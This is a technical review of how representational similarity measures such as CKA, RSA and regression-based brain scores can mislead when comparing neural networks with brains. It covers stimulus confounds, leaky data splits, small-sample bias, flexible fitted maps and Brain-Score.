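*Maximizing Representational Divergence via Semantic Restriction*, the winning report, argues that choosing the strangest and most varied images available would backfire in the Red track. Varied images produce a large $MM^\top$, and all the models on the list agree on it because they are good ImageNet classifiers. The team therefore removed the coarse categories by using only dogs and their wild relatives.

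The team took 6,250 candidate pictures from ImageNet's 118 dog breeds and 7 kinds of wild canid. They ran the pictures through 25 networks that stood in for the full list and searched for the set of 1,000 with the lowest mean CKA. The final selection scored 0.5544 on the official evaluation, which corresponds to a mean CKA of about 0.45. The runner-up scored 0.5499, and an entry in 72nd place scored 0.393, a mean CKA of about 0.61.

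Here too, the submission with the higher proxy score had the lower official score. The team's earlier submission used only 11 stand-in networks, all taking images 224 pixels wide, and scored 0.584 on that proxy but 0.547 officially. The later submission used 25 stand-ins covering a range of resolutions, and scored 0.559 on its proxy and 0.554 officially. The two proxies used different networks, so their scores were not directly comparable.

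Restricting the pictures to dogs makes $M$ zero only if we count all 125 kinds of animal in them as one class. The models learned to separate these kinds as different classes, so some of the remaining CKA of 0.45 may be agreement about breeds. *Dogs aren't Cars* therefore goes too far in claiming that the restriction removes the categorical signal entirely. The winning score also came from both the restriction to dogs and a long search among the dog pictures, so we can't tell from it how much either contributed.

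The winning report recommends evaluating similarity on stimuli without coarse class structure. This would suit a researcher who wants to know whether two networks represent individual pictures similarly, but it would remove the part of the comparison that matters to a researcher interested in categories. Scoring the class means and the deviations from them separately would keep both parts.

### Different features with the same distances

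Two systems can also produce similar distances between stimuli while using different features of them. *The pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) calls this a mimic effect. It arises when two features of the stimuli vary together, so that a system that responds to either one produces much the same RDM.

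Their clearest demonstration uses VGG-16, an image classifier, and the ten classes of CIFAR-10. They first trained the network normally and measured how far apart it placed the classes. Then they chose ten pixel positions, one per class, so that the distances between them correlated with the distances between the classes, and marked each image with a single pixel at its class's position. A second network, trained on the marked images, learned to rely on that pixel alone, classifying marked images perfectly and unmarked ones at chance.

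On pictures with the pixel, RSA between the two networks was close to the value for two normally trained networks. It was much lower when the pixel positions were unrelated or negatively related to the class distances. On pictures without the pixel, RSA was always low.

Dujmović and colleagues then replaced the normal network with recordings from macaque inferior temporal cortex. They placed small patches on the pictures according to the macaque RDM. A network that relied only on the patches matched the recordings as well as a network trained on ImageNet and then on the unmarked pictures did.

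One objection is that the pixel positions came from the target's own RDM, and natural images are unlikely to contain such a convenient regularity. In their last demonstration, which partly answers this objection, Dujmović and colleagues placed the pixels according to the hierarchy of categories in a well-known set of stimuli, with animate things closer to one another than to inanimate things, faces closer to one another than to bodies, and so on. The resulting network correlated with human inferior temporal cortex as well as a normally trained one did. The correlation dropped when the positions were random.

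Many natural features could follow such a hierarchy. Dogs resemble cats more than they resemble airplanes, in both shape and surface texture. This may help explain why convolutional networks, which rely heavily on texture to classify objects, have high RSA scores with the human visual system, which relies mainly on shape.

These experiments show that the wrong feature can produce a score as high as a normal network's, but they don't measure how much of a normal network's score comes from such features. The networks also received marked pictures, while the monkeys and people saw the originals. So I don't think the experiments fully support the researchers' conclusion that a mistaken inference from high RSA is "not just possible but also probable".

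Whether this counts as a failure of RSA depends partly on what a representation is. Dujmović and colleagues describe a holist view, on which a representation gets its meaning from its relations to the system's other representations. On this view, two systems with the same distances between their representations have similar representations by definition. On the externalist view, which they attribute to most neuroscientists and psychologists, what each system responds to in the world matters. The pixel network and the normal network share geometry on the marked pictures but not function, and their geometries stop matching once the pixel is removed.

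Dujmović and colleagues conclude that RSA is safer for rejecting models than for selecting them, since a correct model must reproduce the brain's pattern of distances. Rejecting a model for a low score still requires care, because harmless duplicate units can lower the score.

If shape and texture produce nearly the same distances between the training stimuli, a network can achieve a low RSA loss by using either, regardless of which one the brain uses. Choosing stimuli in which shape and texture vary independently would let the loss distinguish between them.

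### Sentence length, position and leaky data splits

Regression scores have similar problems, and the best-documented cases come from language research. Researchers record brain activity while people read or hear a text, then compute a regression score, often called a brain score, for a language model given the same text. In 2021, Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 models this way on three datasets. The best was GPT2-XL, with about 1.5 billion parameters, which on one dataset accounted for all the variance that the noise ceiling allowed. Even untrained models scored surprisingly well, and the researchers suggested that the transformer architecture itself might make a model's computations more brain-like.

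*What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi et al., 2024) reanalysed the same three datasets, concentrating on brain scans of people reading short passages, with one scan for each sentence. The earlier study had split the sentences at random between fitting and testing, so sentences from the same passage often appeared in both sets. This leaks information from the fitting set into the test set, because scans taken close together in time resemble each other for reasons that have little to do with the text.

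Feghhi and colleagues measured the leak with a set of features that had no linguistic content. The features had similar values for neighboring sentences within a passage and unrelated values for sentences from different passages. With random splits, they predicted the scans better than GPT2-XL did. They accounted for 82% of the variance that GPT2-XL explained in one of the dataset's two experiments and 63% in the other.

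Holding out whole passages stops the leak, and by construction the features then predict nothing. It also changes which layers of GPT2-XL look most brain-like, from the early and late layers under random splits to the middle layers. Across layers, the two sets of scores had correlations of −0.93 and −0.76 in the two experiments, so a researcher who picked a layer using the random-split scores would have tended to pick a poor one.

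Feghhi and colleagues then asked what the models were predicting once the leak was gone. For untrained GPT2-XL, the number of words in a sentence and the sentence's position in the passage together accounted for 98% of the variance the model explained in one experiment and 100% in the other.

The untrained model's activations reflect sentence length and position for simple reasons. One function in each layer turns inputs that average zero into outputs with a positive average, and the researchers summed the activations over all the words in a sentence, so longer sentences produced larger totals. Even before training, the model also adds a fixed vector to each word according to its position in the text, so sentences at the same position in different passages have similar activations.

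Trained GPT2-XL did better, but mostly for reasons that do not involve understanding words in context. Adding static word embeddings, which give each word the same vector in every sentence, brought the share of GPT2-XL's explained variance that could be accounted for to 81% and 90%. Adding features for word senses and sentence structure raised it to 90% and 98%. GPT2-XL alone explained only 3.2% and 3.7% of the held-out variance, averaged over the brain's language areas.

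These percentages show that this dataset gives little evidence that GPT2-XL and the brain have anything more in common, but they do not rule it out. Feghhi and colleagues acknowledge that the gap between simple features and language models could be much larger in datasets with more recordings per person.

A larger follow-up, *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026), tested dozens of models without leaky splits. Models that read only from left to right, like GPT2-XL, no longer consistently beat models that read in both directions. This removed one of the 2021 study's main reasons for thinking the brain is organized around predicting the next word. But models that use context still beat static word embeddings on all three datasets. Hadidi and colleagues say many studies avoid these mistakes and that their paper is not a blanket critique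 of the field.

Nastase (2025), in *Open reviews*, reviewed an earlier version of the paper. He agreed that random splits are wrong for recordings of this kind but objected that the three datasets are small and unusual. In these datasets, the link between a model's skill at next-word prediction and its brain score disappears, but it has been found in larger ones, including a study of 100 people. A spot check of papers he knew also suggested that most published work already holds out continuous stretches of data.

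*Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) reports that language models predicted brain activity in people listening to stories in Mandarin, English and French, so the match is not limited to a few small datasets. But the score's variation across layers did not follow the models' surprisal, a measure of how unexpected each word is, or the intrinsic dimensionality of their representations. The paper concludes that the alignment is robust but less informative about shared computation than researchers had assumed.

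The 2024 result implies that training a model with a similarity loss to predict those reading scans would reward it for representing sentence length and position, which it could do without learning anything about how people understand language. With random splits, the loss would also reward it for giving neighboring sentences similar representations.

### Untrained networks and early visual cortex

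An untrained network is a useful baseline because any similarity it has to the brain must come from the stimuli, the architecture and the method of comparison. Random filters preserve much of the structure in their input, so two bright pictures often produce similar responses in an untrained network, as they may in the brain.

Several studies have found that untrained convolutional networks match or beat trained ones in similarity to primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area to process visual input. One of them, *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026), concludes that any comparison of trained models with brain data should include an untrained network of the same architecture, because without one, researchers cannot separate the effects of learning from those of the architecture.

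*Evaluation Resolution Confounds Learning-Rule Comparisons in Model-Brain RSA of Early Visual Cortex* (2026) found that the untrained network's advantage depends on the size of the test images. The untrained network was ahead when the images were 224 pixels wide, but not at 32 pixels, the size used in training.

Leutenegger (2026), in *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1*, then traced his earlier finding to a choice about normalization. The brain data are scans of three people viewing 720 pictures of objects. The RDM uses correlation distance to compare the patterns of voxel activity for each pair of pictures. Each voxel has its own average response over all the pictures, and unless the researcher subtracts these averages, every pattern contains the same profile. The distance between two pictures then depends partly on how strongly each pattern correlates with that profile.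 As a result, the RDM mostly reflects how strongly each picture activated V1, which depends on the picture's contrast.

The untrained network's RDM happened to reflect response strength even more than the trained network's did. Removing the shared profile reduced the untrained network's lead in RSA from 0.030 to 0.005. Leutenegger predicted that the lead would also appear in a second dataset, with eight people, if he left the profile in. The lead there was 0.116, and it disappeared (−0.009) when he removed the effect of response strength from both RDMs. With that dataset's standard normalization, the untrained network did not lead in any of 28 versions of the analysis.

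With ridge regression, the trained network predicted V1 better than the untrained one in both datasets. But maps of luminance and local contrast alone predicted V1 better than any of the networks. In the second dataset, the networks reached only 10–15% of the lower estimate of the noise ceiling. Beating an untrained network is therefore a weak test of a V1 model, and beating the luminance and contrast maps is a harder one.

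This evidence comes mostly from one independent researcher using small networks, and 24 of the 88 predictions he had written down in advance failed. He has also corrected another of his papers, *Supervised Training Rapidly Degrades Early Visual Cortex Alignment* (2026), which originally reported that learning rules closer to biology preserve a network's similarity to V1 better than backpropagation, the standard training method. A software bug had caused the networks trained with two of those rules to renormalize their activations for every batch of test images. With the bug fixed, one of the rules reduced the similarity more than backpropagation did. Even the finding that training lowers similarity to V1 depended on choices in the analysis.

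These reversals matter more for training than for measurement. If someone used the unnormalized scans as the target of an RSA loss, a network could reduce the loss by making its overall activation pattern follow each picture's contrast, without developing edge detectors or anything else that neuroscientists associate with V1.

### Removing a known regularity

If researchers know which regularity is causing the trouble, they can try to subtract it before computing the score. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, do this for similarities already present in the input. They compute a table $K_0$ of similarities between the raw images and subtract as much of it as possible from each network's own table $K$:

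$$\tilde K=K-\hat\alpha K_0,\qquad \hat\alpha=\frac{\langle K_0,K\rangle}{\langle K_0,K_0\rangle}.$$

This is an ordinary regression of one table's entries on the other's. For CKA, the correction also removes any negative eigenvalues that the subtraction creates, because CKA requires a table that could have come from a real set of responses. The corrected tables are then compared as usual, and the scores still ignore rotations and changes of overall scale.

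Their opening example compares the first layers of ResNet image classifiers on 20 CIFAR-10 pictures. Two networks with heavily randomized weights had a CKA of 0.99, higher than the 0.95 between a network trained on ImageNet and a copy trained further on CIFAR-10. After the correction, the random pair scored 0.43 and the trained pair 0.72, which is the expected order.

In a larger test, Cui and colleagues compared a network trained on ImageNet with 50 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and counted how many of these pairs scored clearly higher than pairs of random networks. On average across the networks' eight blocks of layers, 24% of the trained pairs did so with ordinary CKA and 50% with corrected CKA. The correction raised the figure for RSA from 2% to 25%.

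All of this improvement was in the first four blocks. In the last four, no score distinguished the trained pairs from the random ones. Cui and colleagues suggest that the later layers of the two networks really are different because ImageNet and CIFAR-10 contain different classes.

The method assumes that input similarity contributes linearly to representational similarity. Cui and colleagues report that nonlinear terms did not improve the fit. A larger limitation is that the correction removes only what is in $K_0$. Raw pixel similarity is a poor indicator of whether two pictures both show dogs, so subtracting it would leave most agreement about categories in place.

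One could put the categories into $K_0$ instead. In the example with two models and two classes, a table that records only whether two pictures belong to the same class would account for the whole shared axis, and CKA would fall from 0.91 to about 0. With more classes, a single coefficient $\hat\alpha$ cannot remove several class differences of unequal strength, but subtracting each class's mean response from the representation removes them all.

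Subtraction can also remove too much. V1 responds to contrast, so a model of V1 should too, and a score corrected for contrast would leave out part of what V1 does. The pixel in Dujmović and colleagues' experiments was easy to correct for only because they had put it there. A network trained on a corrected score could still exploit any regularity that the researcher had not included in $K_0$.

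## Small samples and flexible fitted maps

Two unrelated systems can have a high CKA if there are too few stimuli, even when the stimuli have no obvious regularities. With regression scores, a flexible fitted map can also compensate for the differences between two systems that a researcher wants to detect.

### CKA between unrelated data

Suppose both systems respond with independent random numbers of variance 1. There are $n$ stimuli, $p_X$ target units and $p_Y$ model units. Each diagonal entry of the target's Gram matrix compares a stimulus with itself, so it is a sum of $p_X$ squares and comes to about $p_X$. Each off-diagonal entry is a sum of $p_X$ unrelated products, which mostly cancel and leave a number of the order of $\sqrt{p_X}$. The squared Frobenius norm is therefore about $np_X^2+n^2p_X$. In the inner product of the two Gram matrices, only the diagonals add up, to about $np_Xp_Y$.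 Hence

$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{\left(1+\dfrac{n}{p_X}\right)\left(1+\dfrac{n}{p_Y}\right)}}.$$

With 1,000 stimuli, this gives the following values.

| Units in each system | CKA between random responses |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 0.91 |
| 100,000 | 0.99 |

When units greatly outnumber stimuli, the representations of different stimuli hardly resemble each other. Both systems' Gram matrices are then close to a multiple of the identity matrix, so CKA is close to 1 even if the two systems have nothing else in common.

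Real responses are not independent random numbers, but a similar calculation works for them. If someone shuffles the rows of one matrix, so that the responses no longer belong to the right stimuli, the average CKA over all possible shuffles is

$$\frac{\sqrt{D_XD_Y}}{n-1},$$

where $D_X$ and $D_Y$ are the participation ratios of the two sets of responses. This is the CKA to expect by chance. It is high when both systems spread their variance over nearly as many directions as there are stimuli.

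The standard correction sets the diagonal of each Gram matrix to zero and adjusts the centering to match. If $K$ is the Gram matrix with its diagonal removed, $r_i$ is the sum of its row $i$ and $t$ is the sum of all its entries, the corrected table is

$$\tilde K_{ij}=K_{ij}-\frac{r_i+r_j}{n-2}+\frac{t}{(n-1)(n-2)}\quad\text{for } i\neq j,\qquad \tilde K_{ii}=0.$$

Debiased CKA is the cosine between two such tables. It ranges from −1 to 1 instead of 0 to 1, because two systems can agree less than chance would predict.

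Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures*, tested both versions on functional MRI scans of three people who saw 720 images, and on magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records magnetic fields outside the head, from three people who saw 1,854 images. They compared these brain data with two networks, ResNet18 and the recurrent CORnet-S, which was modelled on the visual system. For each comparison, they also computed CKA after shuffling the brain data and after replacing them with random numbers.

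Standard CKA was high for random numbers. It was only slightly higher for the real scans than for shuffled ones, and it did not differ between real and shuffled MEG data. Debiased CKA was about zero for the random, shuffled and MEG data, and small but positive for the real scans. Only the debiased version reproduced the familiar pattern in which early visual areas match early layers and later areas match later layers.

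Murphy and colleagues suggest that standard CKA responds partly to structure typical of brain recordings, because shuffled recordings and random numbers gave different scores. The chance formula offers a simpler explanation for the difference. Random numbers spread their variance over more directions than brain responses do, so they have a higher participation ratio and a higher chance score.

### A loss computed on small batches

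In a similarity loss, $n$ is usually the batch size. For a batch of 32 pictures and a target of 168 neurons whose responses are pure noise, the target's participation ratio is about 26, out of a possible 31 after centering. A network with a participation ratio of 5 would have an expected CKA of about 0.37 with this noise. If the network made its responses to all 32 pictures equally different from one another, its participation ratio would rise to 31 and its CKA to about 0.92.

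Training on standard CKA can therefore lower the loss by spreading the network's variance more evenly, regardless of what the neurons encode. The loss falls less this way when the target contains a strong signal. The loss also depends on the batch size, so values from batches of 32 and 256 are not comparable.

Debiased CKA doesn't reward this, because if all the pictures are equally different from one another, every off-diagonal entry of the Gram matrix is the same and the corrected matrix contains only zeros. However, debiasing does not remove the random variation between batches, and a ratio of two noisy estimates is slightly biased. Averaging the numerator and the terms of the denominator separately over many batches before dividing reduces this bias.

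### Recording too few neurons

Debiased CKA corrects for having few stimuli but not for having few neurons. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, show that it then underestimates the similarity between the full populations. If researchers record $q_X$ and $q_Y$ neurons from populations with participation ratios $D_X$ and $D_Y$, then

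$$\text{debiased CKA}\approx\frac{\text{true CKA}}{\sqrt{\left(1+\dfrac{D_X-1}{q_X}\right)\left(1+\dfrac{D_Y-1}{q_Y}\right)}}.$$

The formula assumes that all neurons have the same variance and that the estimates vary little. For 200 neurons recorded from each of two identical populations with participation ratios of 300, it gives 0.40 instead of 1. The error comes from the denominator, where CKA compares each sample of neurons with itself. Every neuron matches itself perfectly, which makes the denominator too large.

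Chun and colleagues correct this by leaving out the terms that pair a neuron with itself. They tested it on recordings from two monkeys with about 1,000 electrodes each, comparing separate groups of electrodes in the same brain area of the same animal. The true CKA between such groups should average 1. The older estimators gave much lower values that depended on the number of electrodes, while the new one stayed close to 1 even with few electrodes.

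They also explain why the random-number test in the earlier paper did not reveal the problem. The formula multiplies the true CKA, so when the true CKA is zero, as in that test, debiased CKA is correct for any number of neurons.

The new estimator is useful for comparing brain areas, but it would do little to improve a similarity loss. When the target is a fixed recording and the model's whole layer is available, the correction multiplies the score by a constant, so the same network still has the lowest loss. In the example above, a perfect model of the whole area would score about 0.63 against the 200 recorded neurons, while a network that copied those neurons exactly would score 1. Training would therefore eventually favour copying the sample over modelling the whole area, as with recordings from a single patch of cortex.

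### How the spectrum affects a regression score

Regression scores also depend on the number of stimuli available for fitting the map. Canatar, Feather and colleagues (2023), in *A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment*, use a formula for the expected error that has two ingredients. One is the model's spectrum, the list of variances $\mu_i$ of its principal components. The other is the alignment $a_i$, the share of the target's variance that follows the pattern of the model's component $i$ across the stimuli. After fitting on $p$ stimuli, the fraction of the target's variance that the regression fails to predict is

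$$E=\sum_i a_i\,e_i,\qquad e_i=\frac{1}{1-c}\left(\frac{\kappa}{p\mu_i+\kappa}\right)^2,$$

where $\kappa$ and $c$ come from

$$\kappa=\gamma+\kappa\sum_j\frac{\mu_j}{p\mu_j+\kappa},\qquad c=\sum_j\frac{p\mu_j^2}{(p\mu_j+\kappa)^2},$$

and $\gamma$ is the ridge penalty. The quantity $\kappa$ works like a threshold. The regression predicts the part of the target along component $i$ well if $p\mu_i$ is much larger than $\kappa$, and hardly at all if it is much smaller. Even with almost no penalty, $\kappa$ stays above zero when the model has more components than there are training stimuli.

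For example, a model might have 1,000 components of equal variance, with the target spread evenly over 100 of them. With 500 training stimuli and almost no penalty, the expected $R^2$ is 0.50. If the variance of those 100 components becomes ten times as large and nothing else changes, the expected $R^2$ rises to 0.98, even though the model contains the same information and the network's output can stay the same.

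The earlier point that regression without a penalty ignores invertible linear maps applies when the stimuli determine the fitted map. But when units outnumber training stimuli, many maps fit equally well, and a vanishing penalty selects the one with the smallest weights, which favours components with high variance.

Canatar and colleagues tested the formula on 516 layers from 32 networks, using monkey recordings from V1, V2, V4 and inferior temporal cortex. It predicted the measured errors almost perfectly in V4 and inferior temporal cortex ($R^2$ of 0.97) and slightly less well in V1 and V2 ($R^2$ of 0.9), for which there were only 135 images. The team then combined the spectrum of one layer with the alignments of another to see which of the two reduced the error.

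For V1, the spectrum of a network's first layer gave a lower error than that of its last layer, whichever alignments each was paired with. At least on those 135 images, then, early layers predicted V1 better than late layers mainly because of how their variance was distributed. For inferior temporal cortex, by contrast, late layers did better because of their alignments. Alignment also explained why a trained ResNet50 predicted this area better than an untrained one.

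The same total error can also come from failing badly on a few components or moderately on many, and networks with similar scores differed in how their error was spread. The ranking of networks can depend on $p$, the number of stimuli used for fitting, because low-variance components become useful only when $p$ is large. Someone who trains a network on a regression loss can check whether the improvement came from the spectrum by recomputing the trained network's error in this formula with the spectrum it had before training.

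### The dispute over effective dimensionality

Some researchers have proposed that dimensionality is a simpler explanation of which networks predict the brain well. *High-performing neural network models of visual cortex benefit from high latent dimensionality* (Elmoznino and Bonner, 2024) measured the participation ratio, which it calls effective dimensionality, in 568 layers of convolutional networks. Layers with higher effective dimensionality tended to predict held-out responses better in both monkey recordings and human brain scans, even after controlling for depth and number of parameters.

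Elmoznino and Bonner's explanation is partly about probability. A model with one dimension can predict the brain only if that dimension is exactly right, while a model with many dimensions is more likely to include some that matter. If this is the main reason for a good score, the score is weak evidence that the model has learned what the brain specifically represents. But they also found that networks with high effective dimensionality were better at learning new categories, so the extra dimensions seem useful for more than raising the score.

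Canatar and colleagues found no close relationship between effective dimensionality and prediction error in their data. According to their theory, this is because the error depends on alignment as well as on the spectrum. The relationship can even reverse. In the example with 1,000 components, making 100 of them larger reduced the model's effective dimensionality from 1,000 to about 330, while $R^2$ nearly doubled.

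Differences in method may explain much of the disagreement. Elmoznino and Bonner compared mostly ResNets and averaged each channel over all image positions before measuring dimensionality. The relationship was weaker without the averaging. Canatar and colleagues did not average, and their networks included Transformers and recurrent networks. Elmoznino and Bonner warn against comparing effective dimensionality across different architectures and note that normalization can rescale the variance of any dimension. High dimensionality may therefore accompany good prediction among similar networks and still be unsafe to optimize.

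### Replacing the brain with a known network

Nobody knows which network is the right model of the brain, so a comparison with brain data cannot show whether a score identifies the right one. Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, replaced the brain with a known network. They compared six networks with very different designs: three convolutional networks (AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet18), the recurrent CORnet-S, a vision transformer, and MLP-Mixer, which uses neither convolution nor attention. One served as the target, and the candidates included a copy of it trained from different starting weights or, for MLP-Mixer, a copy with identical weights.

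The conditions were much better than in a real experiment. The responses had no noise, there were 3,200 images, and the researchers sampled 3,000 units from each target layer. Regression still picked the wrong architecture for several layers of VGG11, ResNet18 and CORnet-S. In one case it matched ResNet18 to CORnet-S, which would have led a neuroscientist to conclude wrongly that the target had recurrent connections. CKA ranked the right architecture first for every target they tested, though some wrong ones came close. The margin grew when they used all the target's units.

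Natural images and pictures of synthetic objects separated the right architecture from the others better than pictures of textures and noise did, even in early layers. Researchers often use textures and noise to test models of early visual areas.

Neuroscientists are more likely to ask about a general design principle than about an exact architecture. Han and colleagues therefore removed the correct architecture from the candidates and tested whether the scores could still distinguish convolution from attention. They compared 12 convolutional networks and 14 vision transformers with three targets, and counted the target layers at which the two groups' scores did not differ significantly.

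| Target | Layers without a significant difference, CKA | Layers without a significant difference, regression |
|---|---|---|
| VGG13 (convolution) | 1 | 3 |
| ResNet34 (convolution) | 7 | 6 |
| ViT-L/16 (attention) | 7 | 1 |

Even where the two groups' average scores differed significantly, their individual scores overlapped widely. Someone comparing one convolutional network with one transformer could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion about which group scored higher on average.

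Han and colleagues also found that AlexNet predicted the monkey recordings about as well as it predicted another AlexNet. Since two networks with the same design can score no higher against each other than one does against the brain, a higher regression score against the brain may not mean a closer match in design. *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026) similarly reports that models with the same architecture and training data tend to predict cortical responses about equally well. It distinguishes them by limiting how many model units the regression can use. In V2, the models then differed mainly in how much their few most predictive units contributed.

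### Recovering the source of human judgments

Avitan and Golan (2025) ran a larger test of this kind with realistic noise in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*. They used 4.5 million human judgments in which a person saw three pictures and chose the odd one out. For each of 20 vision networks, they fitted a square matrix that linearly transforms the network's last representation so that its similarities predict these choices. People agree with the majority choice only about 68% of the time, so Avitan and Golan also adjusted each fitted model until its simulated choices were as variable as people's.

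Avitan and Golan then used one fitted model to generate artificial judgments in place of the human ones. For all 20 networks, including the one that had generated the data, they went back to the original representations and fitted new matrices to the artificial judgments. The test succeeded if the network that had generated the data predicted held-out judgments best. Guessing would succeed 5% of the time. They ran 600 simulations at each of 18 data sizes.

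| Judgments used for fitting | Correct network recovered |
|---|---|
| a few thousand | below 20% |
| 100,000 | below 50% |
| 4.2 million | below 80% |

The mistakes were systematic. A ResNet-50 that OpenAI trained to match images with text was often identified as the source of judgments that other networks had generated. Limiting every network to 500 principal components, so that all the matrices had the same size, did not help. Even when the task was only to identify the source's type of training objective, the best predictor matched it in just 73.7% of simulations with 30 networks and 4.2 million judgments.

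Networks were harder to recover if the fitted matrix changed their geometry a lot or left them with high effective dimensionality. Less flexible maps made the correct network easier to identify, but they predicted the human judgments less well. With the full matrix, several networks came close to the noise ceiling on the real judgments, and none was significantly better than all the others. A researcher who chose the map by prediction accuracy alone would therefore choose the one that makes the correct network hardest to identify.

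These percentages depend on the set of networks and apply only to odd-one-out judgments. Recovery might be easier or harder with neural recordings, which provide many continuous responses per stimulus. The test is also easier in one respect than a test on real people, because the right answer was always among the candidates, which is never true with real people.

A fitted map in a similarity loss can lower the loss without any change in the network. Avitan and Golan's fitted matrices improved the match to human similarity judgments for all 20 networks, although the networks were frozen. Someone who trains a network and a map together should therefore compare the result with what the map achieves on the original network.

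### Equal scores, different units and dimensions

Two papers from 2026 argue that even an accurate score leaves out something important. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues, 2026) is about how a population divides its work among units. The researchers treat each unit as a point whose position depends on its responses to all the stimuli. They call this cloud of points the encoding manifold and examine whether it forms separate clusters or a continuum.

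They trained small networks to recognize handwritten digits, with and without an extra loss that pushed units to specialize in one digit. Accuracy stayed at about 98.5%. They then compared networks from both groups with ordinary networks, using 20 training runs per group. Their own measure, Gromov–Wasserstein similarity, compares the distances within two sets of units and doesn't require a known correspondence between the units.

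| Measure | Ordinary networks | Networks with specialized units |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Procrustes $R^2$ | 0.950 | 0.941 |
| Gromov–Wasserstein similarity | 0.958 | 0.502 |

None of the differences in the first three rows was statistically significant, which is unsurprising for scores that ignore rotations. The experiment adds evidence that ordinary training can produce a difference in how units are organized at equal accuracy, and that this difference may have consequences. On heavily blurred digits, the specialized networks were right 28.2% of the time and the ordinary ones 31.8%. This gap is small, and the extra loss might have caused it in some way other than by changing how the units are organized.

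Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prediction Accuracy*, ask which parts of the brain's response a model predicts. They used scans of eight people who had seen the same 515 photographs several times. For each visual area, they split the repetitions in half and predicted the responses in one half from those in the other. The dimensions they could predict consistently form the reference for that area. They then predicted the same area's responses from a network or from another person's brain, and measured how much the predicted responses overlapped with each reference dimension.

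In 29 pairs of a trained and an untrained network with the same architecture, the two networks' prediction accuracy differed by at most 0.01. But in 23 of the pairs, the difference in how fully they recovered the reference dimensions was larger than in nine-tenths of equally accurate pairs of human brains. The trained network recovered more in 21 of those 23 pairs.

A regression loss that sums errors over all voxels would barely distinguish the networks in such a pair. Nakamura and colleagues caution that their profile measures only whether a model's predictions vary along each dimension, not how accurate they are along it. The method also requires repeated measurements, and they have tried it only on early and intermediate visual areas.

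### Why some flexibility is necessary

CKA and RSA don't require a fitted map, but differences between individual brains of the same species lower their scores. When Chun and colleagues compared their two monkeys using the corrected estimator, CKA was about 0.6 in V1, 0.45 in V4 and 0.3 in inferior temporal cortex. A network whose CKA with one monkey's inferior temporal cortex is 0.3 is thus about as similar to it as the other monkey's is. Training the network to a much higher value would mean matching features particular to that monkey.

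A fitted map can allow for such individual differences. In Nakamura and colleagues' study, linear maps from one person's brain to another's recovered about 96% of the leading reference dimension and 87% of the first ten, weighted by how reproducible each dimension was. Avitan and Golan accept the same argument for flexibility, and add that a network could process images much as people do even if its features don't have exactly the right relative sizes. They suggest using the variation between individuals to constrain the maps.

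One way to do so would be to find the most restrictive kind of map that still predicts one brain well from another, and allow networks no more flexibility than that. If a network needs a more flexible map than another person's brain does, the extra flexibility is probably compensating for a difference between the network and human brains in general. The map would still need a recovery test with realistic noise, because a map just flexible enough to connect two brains might also fit many of the wrong networks.

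## Brain-Score as a target for a research community

Brain-Score uses a flexible fitted map to compare many networks with the same brain recordings, then ranks the networks by score. Researchers across the field can therefore optimize the scores by selecting networks that rank highly.

### From recordings to a rank

The first version of *Brain-Score* (Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues, 2018) consists of three tests of how a network handles pictures of objects. Two of the tests use recordings of 88 neurons in visual area V4 and 168 in inferior temporal cortex, taken from a pair of macaque monkeys. The monkeys viewed 2,560 grayscale pictures, each showing an object pasted onto a natural background at a random position, size and angle. They saw each picture about 50 times, for a tenth of a second each time, and the neurons' average firing rates are the target for the network to match.

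To score a layer, the software fits a linear map from its responses to those of the neurons. It uses partial least squares regression, which finds 25 weighted sums of the layer's features that vary closely with the neural responses and predicts every neuron from those sums. The software fits the map on nine tenths of the pictures, tests it on the rest, and rotates through all ten parts. Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), in *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, give the official formula for the inferior temporal recording:

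$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{c}\cdot\frac{1}{10}\sum_{f=1}^{10}\operatorname*{median}_{j}\; r_{j,f}.$$

Here $r_{j,f}$ is the correlation between the predicted and measured responses of neuron $j$ in part $f$. The noise ceiling $c$ is the same correlation computed between two halves of the repeated recordings. It is 0.82 for this recording, so a median correlation of 0.50 becomes a score of 0.61. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026) points out that without a ceiling, a score confounds the quality of the model with the reliability of the data.

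Because the score is a median across neurons, a network could lose all ability to predict the worse-predicted half of them without its score changing.

For the third test, Schrimpf and colleagues used behavioral data from 1,472 people who saw a picture for a tenth of a second and then chose which of two objects it had shown. The score measures whether the network tends to get the same pictures wrong as people do, after subtracting the average difficulty of each pair of objects. A network that never made a mistake would not get a perfect score, because people make mistakes.

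The 2018 ranking used the plain average of the three results. These are four of its 25 networks, with ImageNet accuracy in the last column. The neural scores are raw correlations, not yet divided by the ceiling.

| Network | V4 | Inferior temporal | Behavior | Average | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-169 | 0.663 | 0.606 | 0.378 | 0.549 | 75.9% |
| ResNet-101 | 0.653 | 0.585 | 0.389 | 0.542 | 77.0% |
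| PNASNet | 0.644 | 0.590 | 0.351 | 0.528 | 82.9% |
| AlexNet | 0.631 | 0.589 | 0.245 | 0.488 | 57.7% |

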